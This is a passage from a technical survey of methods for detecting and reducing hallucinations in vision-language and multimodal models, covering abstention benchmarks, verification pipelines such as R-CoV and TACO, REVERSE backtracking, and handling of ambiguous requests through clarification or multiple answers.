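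*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead counts the absent objects mentioned per 100 tokens and still reports an improvement. However, shortening a caption can lower this rate if most of the errors come late. For example, if the first 50 tokens contain one error and the next 50 contain three, keeping only the first 50 lowers the rate from four errors per 100 tokens to two.

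Caption length does not explain every difference between models. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The model with the shortest captions, at 63.5 words, had the highest caption-level CHAIR, at 39.4%. A fair comparison would match caption lengths and report coverage (here, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions).

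### Declining to answer questions about images

In selective visual question answering, a model can abstain from answering a question about an image. Whitehead and colleagues (2022) gave early visual models this option and trained a separate selector that used the model's representations of the image, the question and the answer to estimate whether the answer was right. The system answered only if the estimate passed a cut-off. A low estimate could mean that the image lacked the answer or that the model had failed to find it.

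ReCoVERR (2024) looks for more visual evidence before abstaining. Suppose a vision-language model says that a man is waiting for a bus, but its confidence is too low. A language model writes related questions, such as whether there is a bus stop sign or whether the man is looking down the road. The vision-language model answers them, and the system keeps only the high-confidence answers. If these support the original answer, the system gives it. Otherwise, it abstains. This can reduce over-abstention, but a model that mistakes a parking sign for a bus stop sign may find support for a wrong answer.

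Some questions cannot be answered from the image. *Dr. No* (2026) uses two tests of whether models recognize such questions. UNK-VQA contains questions made unanswerable by, for example, replacing a noun or changing an attribute. MM-UPD pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version in which, for instance, the image and question don't match or the right option is missing.

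MM-UPD's main score, dual accuracy, counts a pair of questions only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that always abstains therefore scores zero. If a model answers 80% of the solvable questions correctly and abstains on 70% of the unsolvable ones, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

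Editing an image to make a question unanswerable can leave signs that a model can detect without the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the images identified the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. The paper therefore introduces a new test built from unedited photographs. It also points out that asking a model directly whether a question is answerable, as many tests do, doesn't show whether the model would abstain without being asked.

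HaloQuest, a set of more than 600 image questions, includes questions with false premises, questions with too little visual information, and difficult questions that do have answers. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, report these accuracies:

| Model | False premise | Too little information | Difficult but answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 17.1% | 10.7% | 39.5% |
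| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, after further training | 25.4% | 26.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 68.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.7% | 92.5% | 56.3% |

The two commercial models were much better at recognizing bad questions but only slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL at the difficult answerable ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its own scores may be too high. All four models are from 2025 or earlier.

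### Checking a finished description

Woodpecker (2023) was an early system for correcting image descriptions. It takes an image and a finished answer and works much like the document-based checkers, with vision models in place of a search engine:

1. A language model lists the main objects in the answer.
2. It writes questions about their existence, number and attributes.
3. An object detector looks for the objects, and a visual question-answering model checks their attributes.
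4. The system turns the results into a list of claims about the image.
5. The language model rewrites the answer to match these claims.

When Wu and colleagues reran Woodpecker on LLaVA-1.5, the gains on CHAIR were small. The object-level score fell from 15.4% to 14.8%, and the caption-level score fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 54% to 58%. Wu and colleagues suggest that one round of correction may not be enough because mistakes carry over from one stage to the next.

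R-CoV dispenses with the external detector. It is a visual version of chain-of-verification that checks each object against a region of the image:

1. The vision-language model answers the question or describes the image.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, lists the objects in the answer.
3. The vision-language model gives the coordinates of a box around each object.
4. The software draws the box on the image in red, and the vision-language model describes what is in it seven times.
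5. GPT-3.5 checks whether each description mentions the object.
6. GPT-3.5 removes objects that fail the check and rewrites the answer.

For the skier's backpack, LLaVA-1.5 drew a box around the skier, but none of its descriptions of that region mentioned a backpack. The check works because the description prompt gives the region's coordinates without naming the object, so the model cannot simply repeat its claim. The original chain-of-verification method hides the draft from the model for the same reason.

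An object fails if fewer than 10% of the descriptions mention it, which with seven descriptions means none do. Xie and colleagues tested R-CoV on four open models.

| Model | POPE accuracy | Caption-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | F1 score for objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.6% → 87.0% | 88% → 64% | 32.1% → 21.7% | 60.1 → 64.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.4% → 85.9% | 46% → 34% | 13.0% → 9.2% | 66.0 → 67.1 |
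| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.0% → 91.6% | 52% → 30% | 16.2% → 8.7% | 73.2 → 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.2% → 88.0% | 42% → 30% | 8.3% → 6.9% | 73.0 → 74.4 |

The F1 scores rose for every model, so R-CoV did not lower CHAIR just by deleting objects indiscriminately. But the tests were small. POPE has 9,000 questions, but Xie and colleagues used only 900, so the gain for Qwen2.5-VL amounts to 16 questions. Every caption-level CHAIR figure they report is an even whole number, which suggests they used only 50 captions. If so, the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL came from six captions.

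Their test of different cut-offs gives an idea of the random variation. With seven descriptions, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4 both reject an object if at most two descriptions mention it, yet LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.0% with one and 87.7% with the other. R-CoV beat LogicCheckGPT, its closest rival on this model, by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers' standard box colour, line width and cut-off are also the ones that scored highest when they compared options on POPE itself. The advantage over no checking is much larger for the three older models, so it is more convincing.

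Cropping the image to the box lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 83.9%, below its score without checking. The model seems to need the surrounding scene to recognize objects, even though the scene can also mislead it about which objects are present.

### Scoring separate claims

*Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents TACO, a method that checks attributes and relationships as well as objects. TACO takes an image, a question and the model's first answer. A language model (Claude 3 or 3.7 Sonnet in the main tests) splits the answer into claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a truck?" or "Is the plate round?" It then rewords each question several times, because small changes in wording can change a vision-language model's answer.

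The vision-language model answers every version with the image in view, and the system takes the majority answer. It measures confidence in one of two ways. Self-consistency is the share of answers that agree with the majority. Self-confidence also uses the probability of each answer:

self-confidence = (1/n) × Σ (probability of each answer that agrees with the majority)

Suppose four of five versions get the answer "no", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Self-consistency is 4/5, or 0.8, and self-confidence is 3.2/5, or 0.64. Finally, the language model uses the more confident answers to revise the first response.

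On the full set of POPE questions, the version of TACO with self-confidence and Claude 3 Sonnet raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.6% to 87.4%. It raised the other main model, CogVLM2, only from 86.4% to 86.5%, and CogVLM2's accuracy dropped to 85.6% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3 Sonnet. Visual contrastive decoding, a simpler method that compares the model's predictions for the original and a distorted image, reached 87.7% on CogVLM2, so the paper's claim that TACO consistently outperforms this method does not hold for CogVLM2 on POPE. In a separate test, the version with self-consistency raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 86.3% to 87.8%.

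TACO makes models say yes less often, which may explain part of this pattern. On HallusionBench, a test with misleading images and questions, LLaVA-1.5 said yes 12 percentage points too often, and TACO reduced the excess to 2 points or less. TACO overcorrected CogVLM2, which went from saying yes 17 points too often to 7 or 8 points not often enough.

The models' answers to reworded questions disagreed more on questions they got wrong, which made disagreement a useful warning sign. However, both models often gave inconsistent or random answers to negative questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. TACO therefore uses only positive questions.

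### Backtracking during generation

Wu and colleagues' method, REVERSE, checks each phrase as the model writes it. The researchers train the model to put a marker at the start of each important phrase and one of two markers at the end, depending on whether the image supports the phrase. The training set has 6.8 million question-answer pairs, 2.9 million of them with a deliberate error, such as "a green glass bottle" in place of "a red plastic cup". As in Fanar's training, the loss excludes the false phrases.

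When the model finishes a phrase, the software checks the probability of the "unsupported" marker. If it exceeds a threshold, the software takes these steps:

1. It deletes the text back to the last supported phrase and has the model write again with more randomness.
2. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence.
3. It can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the suspect phrases.
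4. After 50 failed attempts, it returns the answer with a warning that it detected a hallucination it could not correct.

REVERSE usually uses a threshold of only 0.003 for LLaVA models because the probability of the marker stays low even when a phrase is wrong. On 500 COCO images, the method reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR from 15.4% to 10.3% at the object level and from 50.0% to 37.0% at the caption level. A threshold ten times stricter reduced these figures to 6.1% and 13.6%.

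AMBER, a test with 1,004 images to describe, shows the cost of the stricter threshold. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 from two studies.

| Study | Method | Object-level CHAIR | Coverage | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No checking | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| | Woodpecker | 6.9% | 48.9% | 30.4% |
| | REVERSE, usual threshold | 6.0% | 52.2% | 30.4% |
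| | REVERSE, stricter threshold | 4.0% | 26.9% | 10.2% |
| Liu, Xuan and colleagues | No checking | 11.7% | 51.1% | 49.5% |
| | TACO with self-confidence | 6.4% | 49.0% | 28.8% |

With the usual threshold, REVERSE made fewer errors and mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image. The stricter threshold gave a better CHAIR score, but the captions mentioned only about half as many objects as before, so CHAIR alone is not enough to choose between the two.

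The two studies' results without checking differ greatly, although both studies used the same model and test. Wu and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token each time, while Liu, Xuan and colleagues used random sampling, so part of TACO's improvement may come from undoing errors that random sampling introduced.

REVERSE does not help with yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE was 85.9% with and without it. Rewriting a one-word answer gains little because it has fewer possible replacements than a wrong phrase in a description.

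With this method, the model also often abstained by giving an empty answer when a question had a false premise or too little information. The researchers took an empty answer as a sign that the question was unanswerable and asked the model to explain what was wrong with it. On HaloQuest, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 17.1% to 31.8% on questions with false premises and from 10.7% to 26.9% on questions with too little information.

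Accuracy on the difficult but answerable questions fell from 39.5% to 31.5%. With the stricter threshold it dropped to 18.7%, while accuracy on questions with too little information rose to 58.8%. The model became more likely to abstain in general, and the gain on unanswerable questions overstates how much better it became at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Video and audio

Video adds another source of error, because a model can answer a question about sound from the picture. If a clip shows a dog and someone asks whether barking can be heard, the model may say yes because it has detected a dog. In *OmniConfess*, Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to find and correct such errors in models that accept text, images, audio and video.

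OmniConfess removes one input channel, such as the audio, and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's original answer. It then does the same for the other channels. It keeps the answer fixed because, if the model generated a new one, a different first word could change everything after it.

For a yes-or-no question, the method uses the margin F, the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the alternative's. The contribution of a channel is

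contribution = F with all channels − F without that channel

Suppose the model gives "yes, barking is audible" a probability of 80%. The probability falls to 30% without the video and rises to 85% without the audio. The margins are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The video therefore contributes 2.23, and the audio contributes −0.35.

Rules for each task specify which channels are relevant. The correction replaces the original margin with the total contribution of the relevant channels. Here only the audio is relevant and its contribution is negative, so the answer changes to "no". For longer answers, OmniConfess calculates each token's risk from the contributions and rewrites only the high-risk passages.

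This procedure can correct an answer based on the wrong channel, but not one based on a misperception of the right channel. If the model mistakes a squeaking door for a bark, the audio contributes to "yes" and the correction keeps that answer. The rules must also identify the right channel, which is easy for "Is barking audible?" but harder for "Is the dog angry?"

Rong and colleagues collected 3,540 hard examples from six existing datasets. The table gives F1 scores for two of the datasets, CMM and AVHBench, which combine audio, video and text.

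| Model | Test | No correction | Several samples | OmniConfess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | CMM | 70.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| | AVHBench | 19.4 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | CMM | 74.6 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| | AVHBench | 19.0 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B | CMM | 76.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| | AVHBench | 18.7 | 17.4 | 21.1 |

The "several samples" column shows self-consistency, which samples several answers and chooses the most common one. On CMM, OmniConfess did much better than self-consistency with the smallest model but slightly worse with Qwen3-Omni. On AVHBench, where the models write longer answers, OmniConfess beat self-consistency with all three models, although the scores were low.

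OmniConfess raised F1 by 6 to 10 points on average across all six datasets. Some of the largest gains were on images and text. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni's F1 score rose from 71.7 to 89.6 on PhD, a set of image questions. The evidence that the method works is therefore stronger for images than for audio and video.

How much an answer depends on the evidence is also a weak guide to its accuracy in general. Zhao and colleagues used a similar measure, the change in a token's probability when they removed the image, to predict hallucinated objects in captions for 50 images. Its AUROC was only 0.588. Knowing which channel a question is about should help OmniConfess, but this result is a reason to test how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

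### Longer reasoning

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five visual tests, at both three and seven billion parameters, even though reasoning training had helped text models correct their own mistakes. Models trained only with reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those first fine-tuned on worked examples.

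The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. The reasoning models gave less weight to the image and more to the written instructions, and longer reasoning increased this difference. In one case, a model correctly identified a grey wall after normal reasoning but got it wrong when the researchers made it reason for longer.

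The comparison with the original models cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the training. To study length by itself, Liu, Xu and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between long and short reasoning, then used it to shift a model's activations toward longer or shorter reasoning. As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Longer reasoning helped with mathematical problems that included diagrams, while accuracy on tests of visual hallucination peaked at short or moderate lengths. Removing the content of the reasoning also lowered accuracy.

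*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, supports the main finding. On AMBER, two seven-billion-parameter reasoning models hallucinated more than the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The final answer usually contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, and almost never when the reasoning was free of them.

Fang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that better reasoning would prevent errors in the answer. Image difficulty may explain some of the link, since models are likely to both reason and answer accurately when an image is easy. Both studies also used fairly small models built on the same family, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that larger models generally balanced reasoning and perception better.

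A model gets no new evidence from rereading a wrong object count. R-CoV and TACO instead prompt it with a narrower question and the image. Checking the objects mentioned in the reasoning this way could catch an error before the final answer depends on it.

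## The argument that models fail by settling on one interpretation

R-CoV and TACO test whether an image supports what a model has written about it. An answer can pass such a test and still be about something other than what the user meant. Suppose a photo shows a brown dog and a black dog, and a user asks, "What colour is the dog?", meaning the black one. The model answers "brown" in all ten samples, so its semantic entropy is 0. A checker then confirms that the photo contains a brown dog, and the system delivers the wrong answer.

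According to one line of argument, many hallucinations begin when the model settles on one interpretation of what a question asks, or of what an image, text or sound shows, and no later step checks it. If that is right, abstention and verification often come too late.

### The premises and their sources

The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and different papers support different parts of it.

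1. The input allows several readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that people routinely leave out details when they ask for something, to save time or by accident.
2. The model commits early to the reading that its biases favour. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, trace such biases to words and ideas that often occur together in the training data.
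3. Later text and later checks inherit that reading. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAD*, describe models that use the remaining evidence to justify an early guess instead of revising it.
4. Methods that act only on the output therefore miss the cause. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) come close to this conclusion in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*. They argue that multimodal models hallucinate partly because they do too little slow thinking, which re-examines an answer step by step, and too little divergent thinking, which considers alternatives.

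"Early" has several meanings in this research. Bhatia and colleagues study the layers a model runs through before it writes a word. Other researchers mean early in the written reasoning, or before the model has used all its inputs. A prompt that asks for alternatives before the answer might help with hasty reasoning, but it may have no effect on a bias within the layers.

### Hallucination or misunderstanding

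"Brown" is a correct answer about one of the dogs, so it is unclear whether the model has hallucinated. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, each claim is checked against a chosen reference, so someone must first decide what the model claimed. The answer is true if it means that the photo contains a brown dog, but false if it means that the dog the user asked about is brown.

One useful test is whether the input makes clear which dog the user means. If the question could refer to either dog, the model has misunderstood the user, and checking its answer against the photo will not reveal the mistake. If the user asked about "the dog by the gate" and only the black dog is by the gate, then "brown" contradicts the photo and is a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

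*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a related distinction between errors in understanding the input and errors in writing the output. In many systems of that period, an encoder represented the input and a decoder wrote from that representation. An encoder that had learned false correlations could misrepresent the input, and a decoder could use the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar entities. Most current chatbots use one network for both jobs, which makes the two kinds of error harder to separate.

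A model can also give a false answer because it misreads the question. In an example from Lin and colleagues, someone asks whether there is an orange in a picture that contains an orange frisbee. The model says yes because the frisbee is orange, but the question was about the fruit, so the answer is false.

Lin and colleagues list four other causes of hallucination: poor perception (a ski pole taken for a fork), objects that look alike (a plate and a bowl), closely related concepts (a handbag and a backpack), and unjustified inference (a laptop assumed from a keyboard). If all of these counted as wrong interpretations, every visual error would support the argument and no result could count against it. The argument is therefore testable only if it concerns inputs that support at least two readings, one of which the model drops.

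### Signs of ambiguity in hidden states

*Looking Beyond the One* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies cases much like the dog photo. It treats a question about an image as ambiguous if several distinct regions each support a valid answer. Under default settings, vision-language models consistently reported less ambiguity than there was, but the researchers could detect the ambiguity in the models' hidden states. They used this signal to decide when a model should answer for several regions, and recovered additional valid answers without excessive hallucination.

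This is good evidence that a model's output can omit information that its activations contain, but weaker evidence about the cause. A probe can find information that the rest of the model does not use, so detecting the second dog in the activations does not show that the model compared both dogs and selected one. A stronger test would change the ambiguity signal directly, keep the instructions the same, and check whether the model starts to mention the second dog.

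### Competing word senses across layers

Bhatia and colleagues try to observe the commitment as it happens. They take the hidden state at the position where the model is about to answer, and compare it, layer by layer, with the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. They keep the best-matching words and sort them into those that fit the context and those that fit a competing reading. Their contextual alignment score is

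score = Σ |cos(h, e)| over words that fit the context / Σ |cos(h, e)| over all the words kept

where h is the hidden state, e is a word's vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the words "river" and "water" have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, and "money" and "finance" have 0.15 and 0.1. The score is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Bhatia and colleagues treat a score below 0.8 as a sign that the competing reading is taking over.

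In one example, the word "river" in the prompt made clear that "bank" meant a riverbank. At layer 15 of Qwen3 0.6B, the best-matching words still centred on the river, but by layers 23 and 27 they centred on money, and the model answered as if the bank were a financial one. In another example, the prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model's most probable answer was Elon Musk.

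Across the test examples, the score at the last layer had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate, which the researchers call the hallucination rate. The tests used four models with 135 million to about one billion parameters.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the last layer the model chooses its next word by comparing the hidden state with the same word vectors. A low score there largely reflects the wrong answer the model is about to give. A middle-layer score that predicted later errors would be better evidence that the drift comes first.

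The researchers also replaced words in the prompt and measured how the output probabilities changed. This shows which words the answer depends on, but not whether the drift causes the error. To test that, someone would have to push the hidden state back towards the river and see whether the answer improved. Such tests can contradict the expected mechanism, as they did for Nguyen and colleagues' answering components.

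### Combining text, images and sound

TRIAD tests whether models can use three kinds of evidence together. Each of its 327 questions comes with a text, an image, a sound clip and a list of possible answers. Five annotators checked that all three inputs together leave only one right answer, and that any two leave more than one.

One benchmark item pairs the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope" with a picture of someone watching another person through a telescope. The speaker has the telescope if the recorded voice is neutral, but the man has it if the voice stresses "man". The benchmark puts related questions like these into 86 groups, and a model passes a group only if it answers every question correctly.

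Kang and colleagues tested 14 systems. The table compares the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with people, who answered a subset of 100 questions.

| Input | Gemini, questions right | Gemini, groups right | People, questions right | People, groups right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with answer options | 90.4% | 71.2% | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| No sound | 82.9% | 51.8% | 68.3% | 60.7% |
| Text only | 85.7% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 18.2% |
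| Everything, without answer options | 18.4% | 4.6% | 88.4% | 79.2% |

Without sound or images, Gemini lost much less accuracy than people did. Kang and colleagues conclude that models form an early hypothesis, usually from the text, and then use the other inputs to justify it.

The group scores support this argument less than they seem to. If Gemini had a 90.4% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would pass about 68% of groups of average size (3.8 questions). It passed 71.2% of groups. Its errors are therefore spread across groups about as independent errors would be, and an unstable reading of the scene isn't needed to explain them.

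If two questions have identical text and differ only in sound, a model given only the text should answer both the same way and get one wrong. Yet Gemini passed 42.6% of the benchmark's question groups from text alone. Differences in the wording of the questions or options probably gave some answers away, so a high score without sound doesn't clearly show that the model committed hastily to one interpretation.

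Annotators sorted 200 errors from all the models by cause. In 35% the model treated speech as a transcript and ignored the tone of voice, in 25.5% it based its answer on the image, in 20% it relied on the question and the options, and in 19.5% it followed the text when it conflicted with the sound. Kang and colleagues regard all four as forms of premature commitment. But when an error had several plausible causes, the annotators were told to record the earliest commitment that made the answer wrong, so the method favours that conclusion. A model that ignores tone may also simply be bad at detecting it.

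Asking the models to reason about each input before choosing barely helped. Gemini's group score rose from 71.2% to 72.5%. This suggests that answering without reasoning first was not the main problem.

The sharp drop in scores without answer options is also hard to interpret. Two models graded the free answers, and one accepted about twice as many of Gemini's as the other (24.1% and 12.7%). Models were also instructed to report ambiguous evidence, but refusals counted as wrong, so some of the lost points may come from caution. TRIAD shows that these models combine evidence less reliably than people do, but it does little to establish whether early commitment is the reason.

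### Errors that pass from reasoning to answer

The third premise has better support. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In R1-Onevision 7B, the hallucination rates of the reasoning and the answer had a correlation above 0.96. As the model wrote its answer, the image received less than 4% of the attention split between the image and the reasoning.

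A difficult image could cause errors in both places, so the correlation does not show that errors in one cause errors in the other. Ma and colleagues therefore looked for the steps where the errors arise. They had GPT-5 label each reasoning step as normal or "divergent" (following associations more than visible evidence), and three annotators checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

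The researchers then intervened using a measure of "visual entropy", E, which is meant to be high when the image gives no clear support for a word. If E exceeds 0.5 during the reasoning, the software multiplies the probability of each candidate word by exp(−0.75 × E), using that word's own value of E. This factor is about 0.55 for a word with E = 0.8 and 0.93 for a word with E = 0.1. The table shows results for PixelReasoner 7B on image descriptions and on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images.

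| Steps adjusted | Descriptions with an absent object | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |

Adjusting the divergent steps reduced errors by almost a third. Shorter descriptions can also lower this measure, but accuracy on POPE's questions about objects also rose, from 85.5% to 87.3% with randomly chosen objects. The small effect on normal steps is partly due to the design, because the penalty can change little where visual entropy is already low. Even so, the result comes from an intervention and supports the view that what a model writes early affects what it gets wrong later.

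The fivefold difference also seems to contradict the argument, mostly because the two papers use "divergent thinking" in different senses. If models hallucinate because they consider too few readings, divergent thinking should make them more accurate. Lin and colleagues use the term for comparing different accounts of what is visible, while Ma and colleagues use it for moving from what is visible to what usually goes with it, as from a keyboard to a laptop. A model can do the first without the second, for example by listing both dogs without inventing a lead for either.

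Asking a model for more interpretations can also lead it to make associations that have no basis in the input, so a system has to check each additional interpretation against the evidence.

### Asking the user

Abstaining on the dog question would prevent the error, but it would also waste the model's ability to identify the colour of both dogs. A clarifying question such as "Do you mean the black dog or the brown one?" uses that ability. The system has to recognize that the request is ambiguous, write a question that distinguishes the possible meanings, wait for the reply and then answer.

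Whether this is worth the user's time depends on how often the model would guess the right reading. Let q be the probability that the user means the reading the model favours. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and the extra question costs the user c points. If the model answers correctly whenever it has the right reading, then answering at once earns q − (1 − q)k on average, and asking earns 1 − c. Asking is better when

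c < (1 − q)(1 + k)

If k = 3, c = 0.2 and users are equally likely to mean either dog, answering at once scores −1 on average, abstaining scores 0 and asking scores 0.8. Asking remains the best choice until q reaches 95%, above which answering at once scores higher.

The model's confidence in its answer is a poor estimate of q, which depends on what users mean. In the example, repeated sampling gives "brown" every time because the model defaults to that reading, although only half of users mean the brown dog. To estimate q, a developer needs records of what users wanted, or at least a method that generates the second reading.

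There is little direct evidence on how clarifying questions compare with other remedies. Saparina and Lapata compare their own method, which answers every reading of a request at once, with ACT, a 2025 method that trains a model to ask when a request is ambiguous. On questions about short passages, the average similarity to the reference answers was 83.0% for their method and 75.1% for ACT. They conclude that listing readings is more effective than asking. But their method used Qwen3 4B, while ACT used an older model, Zephyr 7B, and a simulated user, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the strategy and how much from the model.

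### Giving an answer for each reading

Saparina and Lapata's method suits cases where a second turn is inconvenient. In one of their examples, a passage about the singer Hilary Duff mentions her husband, Mike Comrie, and their son, Luca. The user asks how long the couple were married before they had a child, then asks, "What is his name?" The model should give two interpretations, each with its answer, which is Mike Comrie if the question refers to the husband and Luca if it refers to the son.

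The researchers train the model by reinforcement learning, in these steps:

1. The model examines the request for ambiguity and writes up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. It writes them in sequence, so each new interpretation can differ from the earlier ones.
2. The software matches the model's answers with the known valid answers.
3. If the question has several valid answers, the reward is recall, the share of them that the model gave. Giving only "Luca" earns 0.5.
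4. If the question has one valid answer, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid. Giving the right answer along with two wrong ones earns 1/3.

The training needs only lists of valid answers, which annotators often produce when they disagree, so no one has to write out the interpretations.

The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on two tests. Abg-CoQA contains conversational questions about passages, and Ambrosia contains requests that the model must turn into database queries. "All found" is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every valid answer.

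| Test | Method | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | All found | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Same instructions, no training | 62.3% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 48.1% | 70.3% | 20.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia | Same instructions, no training | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
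| | Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 72.7% | 75.1% | 66.4% | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

The method found more valid answers than either alternative on both tests. It also transferred fairly well to AmbiQT, a set of ambiguous database requests not used in its training. There it found every valid answer for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 21.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on answers.

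The model is weak on clear questions. Saparina and Lapata write that it recognizes when an Abg-CoQA question has a single meaning, but only 40.7% of its answers to such questions were valid, almost the same as without training. It must often have given unnecessary second or third answers. This matters because clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones in the test set by more than seven to one. The model was far more selective on database requests, where software could run each query and verify the result.

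In some of the errors the researchers examined, the model stated a valid interpretation but then gave a wrong fact about it, such as naming the wrong person. Answers therefore still need to be verified after the ambiguity is resolved.

Their results also show that models don't always settle on one interpretation. Without training on ambiguity, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model gave 68.9% of the valid answers to the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions. But smaller reasoning models often did settle on one, writing about it at length without considering another.

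A system can also compare readings to decide whether to abstain. Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, a method from 2026, considers a question under different aspects, such as an academic discipline, a legal setting or a period of time. It abstains if the answers conflict across aspects or if they consistently indicate that the model lacks the knowledge. For the dog photo, if the answers were "brown" and "black", it would be better to ask the user than to decline.

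### Finding the ambiguous phrase

A clarifying question should address the part of the request that causes the trouble. ShaQ, which Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) present in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, tries to find it. In one of their examples, a man wearing a suit enters "the bank", and the user asks whether he wanted to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial one or the side of a river. The method has four steps:

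1. A language model marks the phrases that have more than one plausible meaning.
2. It writes short statements that settle each phrase, such as "The bank is a financial institution".
3. A model answers the question several times under every combination of these statements, and the system groups answers with the same meaning.
4. The system calculates how much the uncertainty falls when it settles each phrase, alone and together with others.

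The calculation divides the entropy of the answers into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average of H(Y | x, c)

Here x is the request, Y the answer and C the set of possible clarifications. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that clarification would remove, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, for instance because the model does not know the answer.

The meaning of one phrase can depend on another. If the man is a bank robber, the riverbank reading mostly disappears. ShaQ therefore uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. With two phrases, each phrase's share is the average of what it removes when its meaning is settled first and when it is settled second.

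Suppose settling "the bank" alone removes 0.5 nats of uncertainty, settling "the man" alone removes 0.3, and settling both removes 0.6. Settling "the bank" removes 0.5 if it is settled first and 0.3 if it is settled second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Settling "the man" removes 0.3 if it is settled first and 0.1 if it is settled second, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to the full 0.6, and the system should ask about the bank first because its share is larger.

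ShaQ could, in principle, detect a case where the model always gives the same answer, because it estimates total uncertainty from the answers under each clarification. If the dog question had one version for each dog, weighted equally, half the answers would be "brown" and half "black", and the entropy would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Semantic entropy for the original question would still be 0.

This works only if the first two steps produce the second reading. A language model performs those steps too, and if it shares the bias that hid the black dog, ShaQ will miss the ambiguity. Lee and colleagues report the best results so far at detecting ambiguous inputs on two text benchmarks, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. Semantic Volume, which also looks for ambiguity by rewriting the question, did little better than guessing in its own paper's tests, so independent tests of ShaQ would be valuable.

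### Debate between models

If a single model settles on one interpretation, using several models might produce others. Lin and colleagues had two copies of the same vision-language model debate yes-or-no questions about objects in an image. They instructed one copy to be conservative and describe only what it was sure of, and the other to be imaginative and use the surroundings to suggest what an object might be.

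1. Each debater answers the question alone.
2. If the first debater says that the object is present, the system asks about its colour and shape, its position and the things near it.
3. The second debater sees only the description of the object's attributes and gives its own judgment.
4. The first debater sees the second one's full reply and reconsiders.
5. If they still disagree, a third copy of the model acts as judge.

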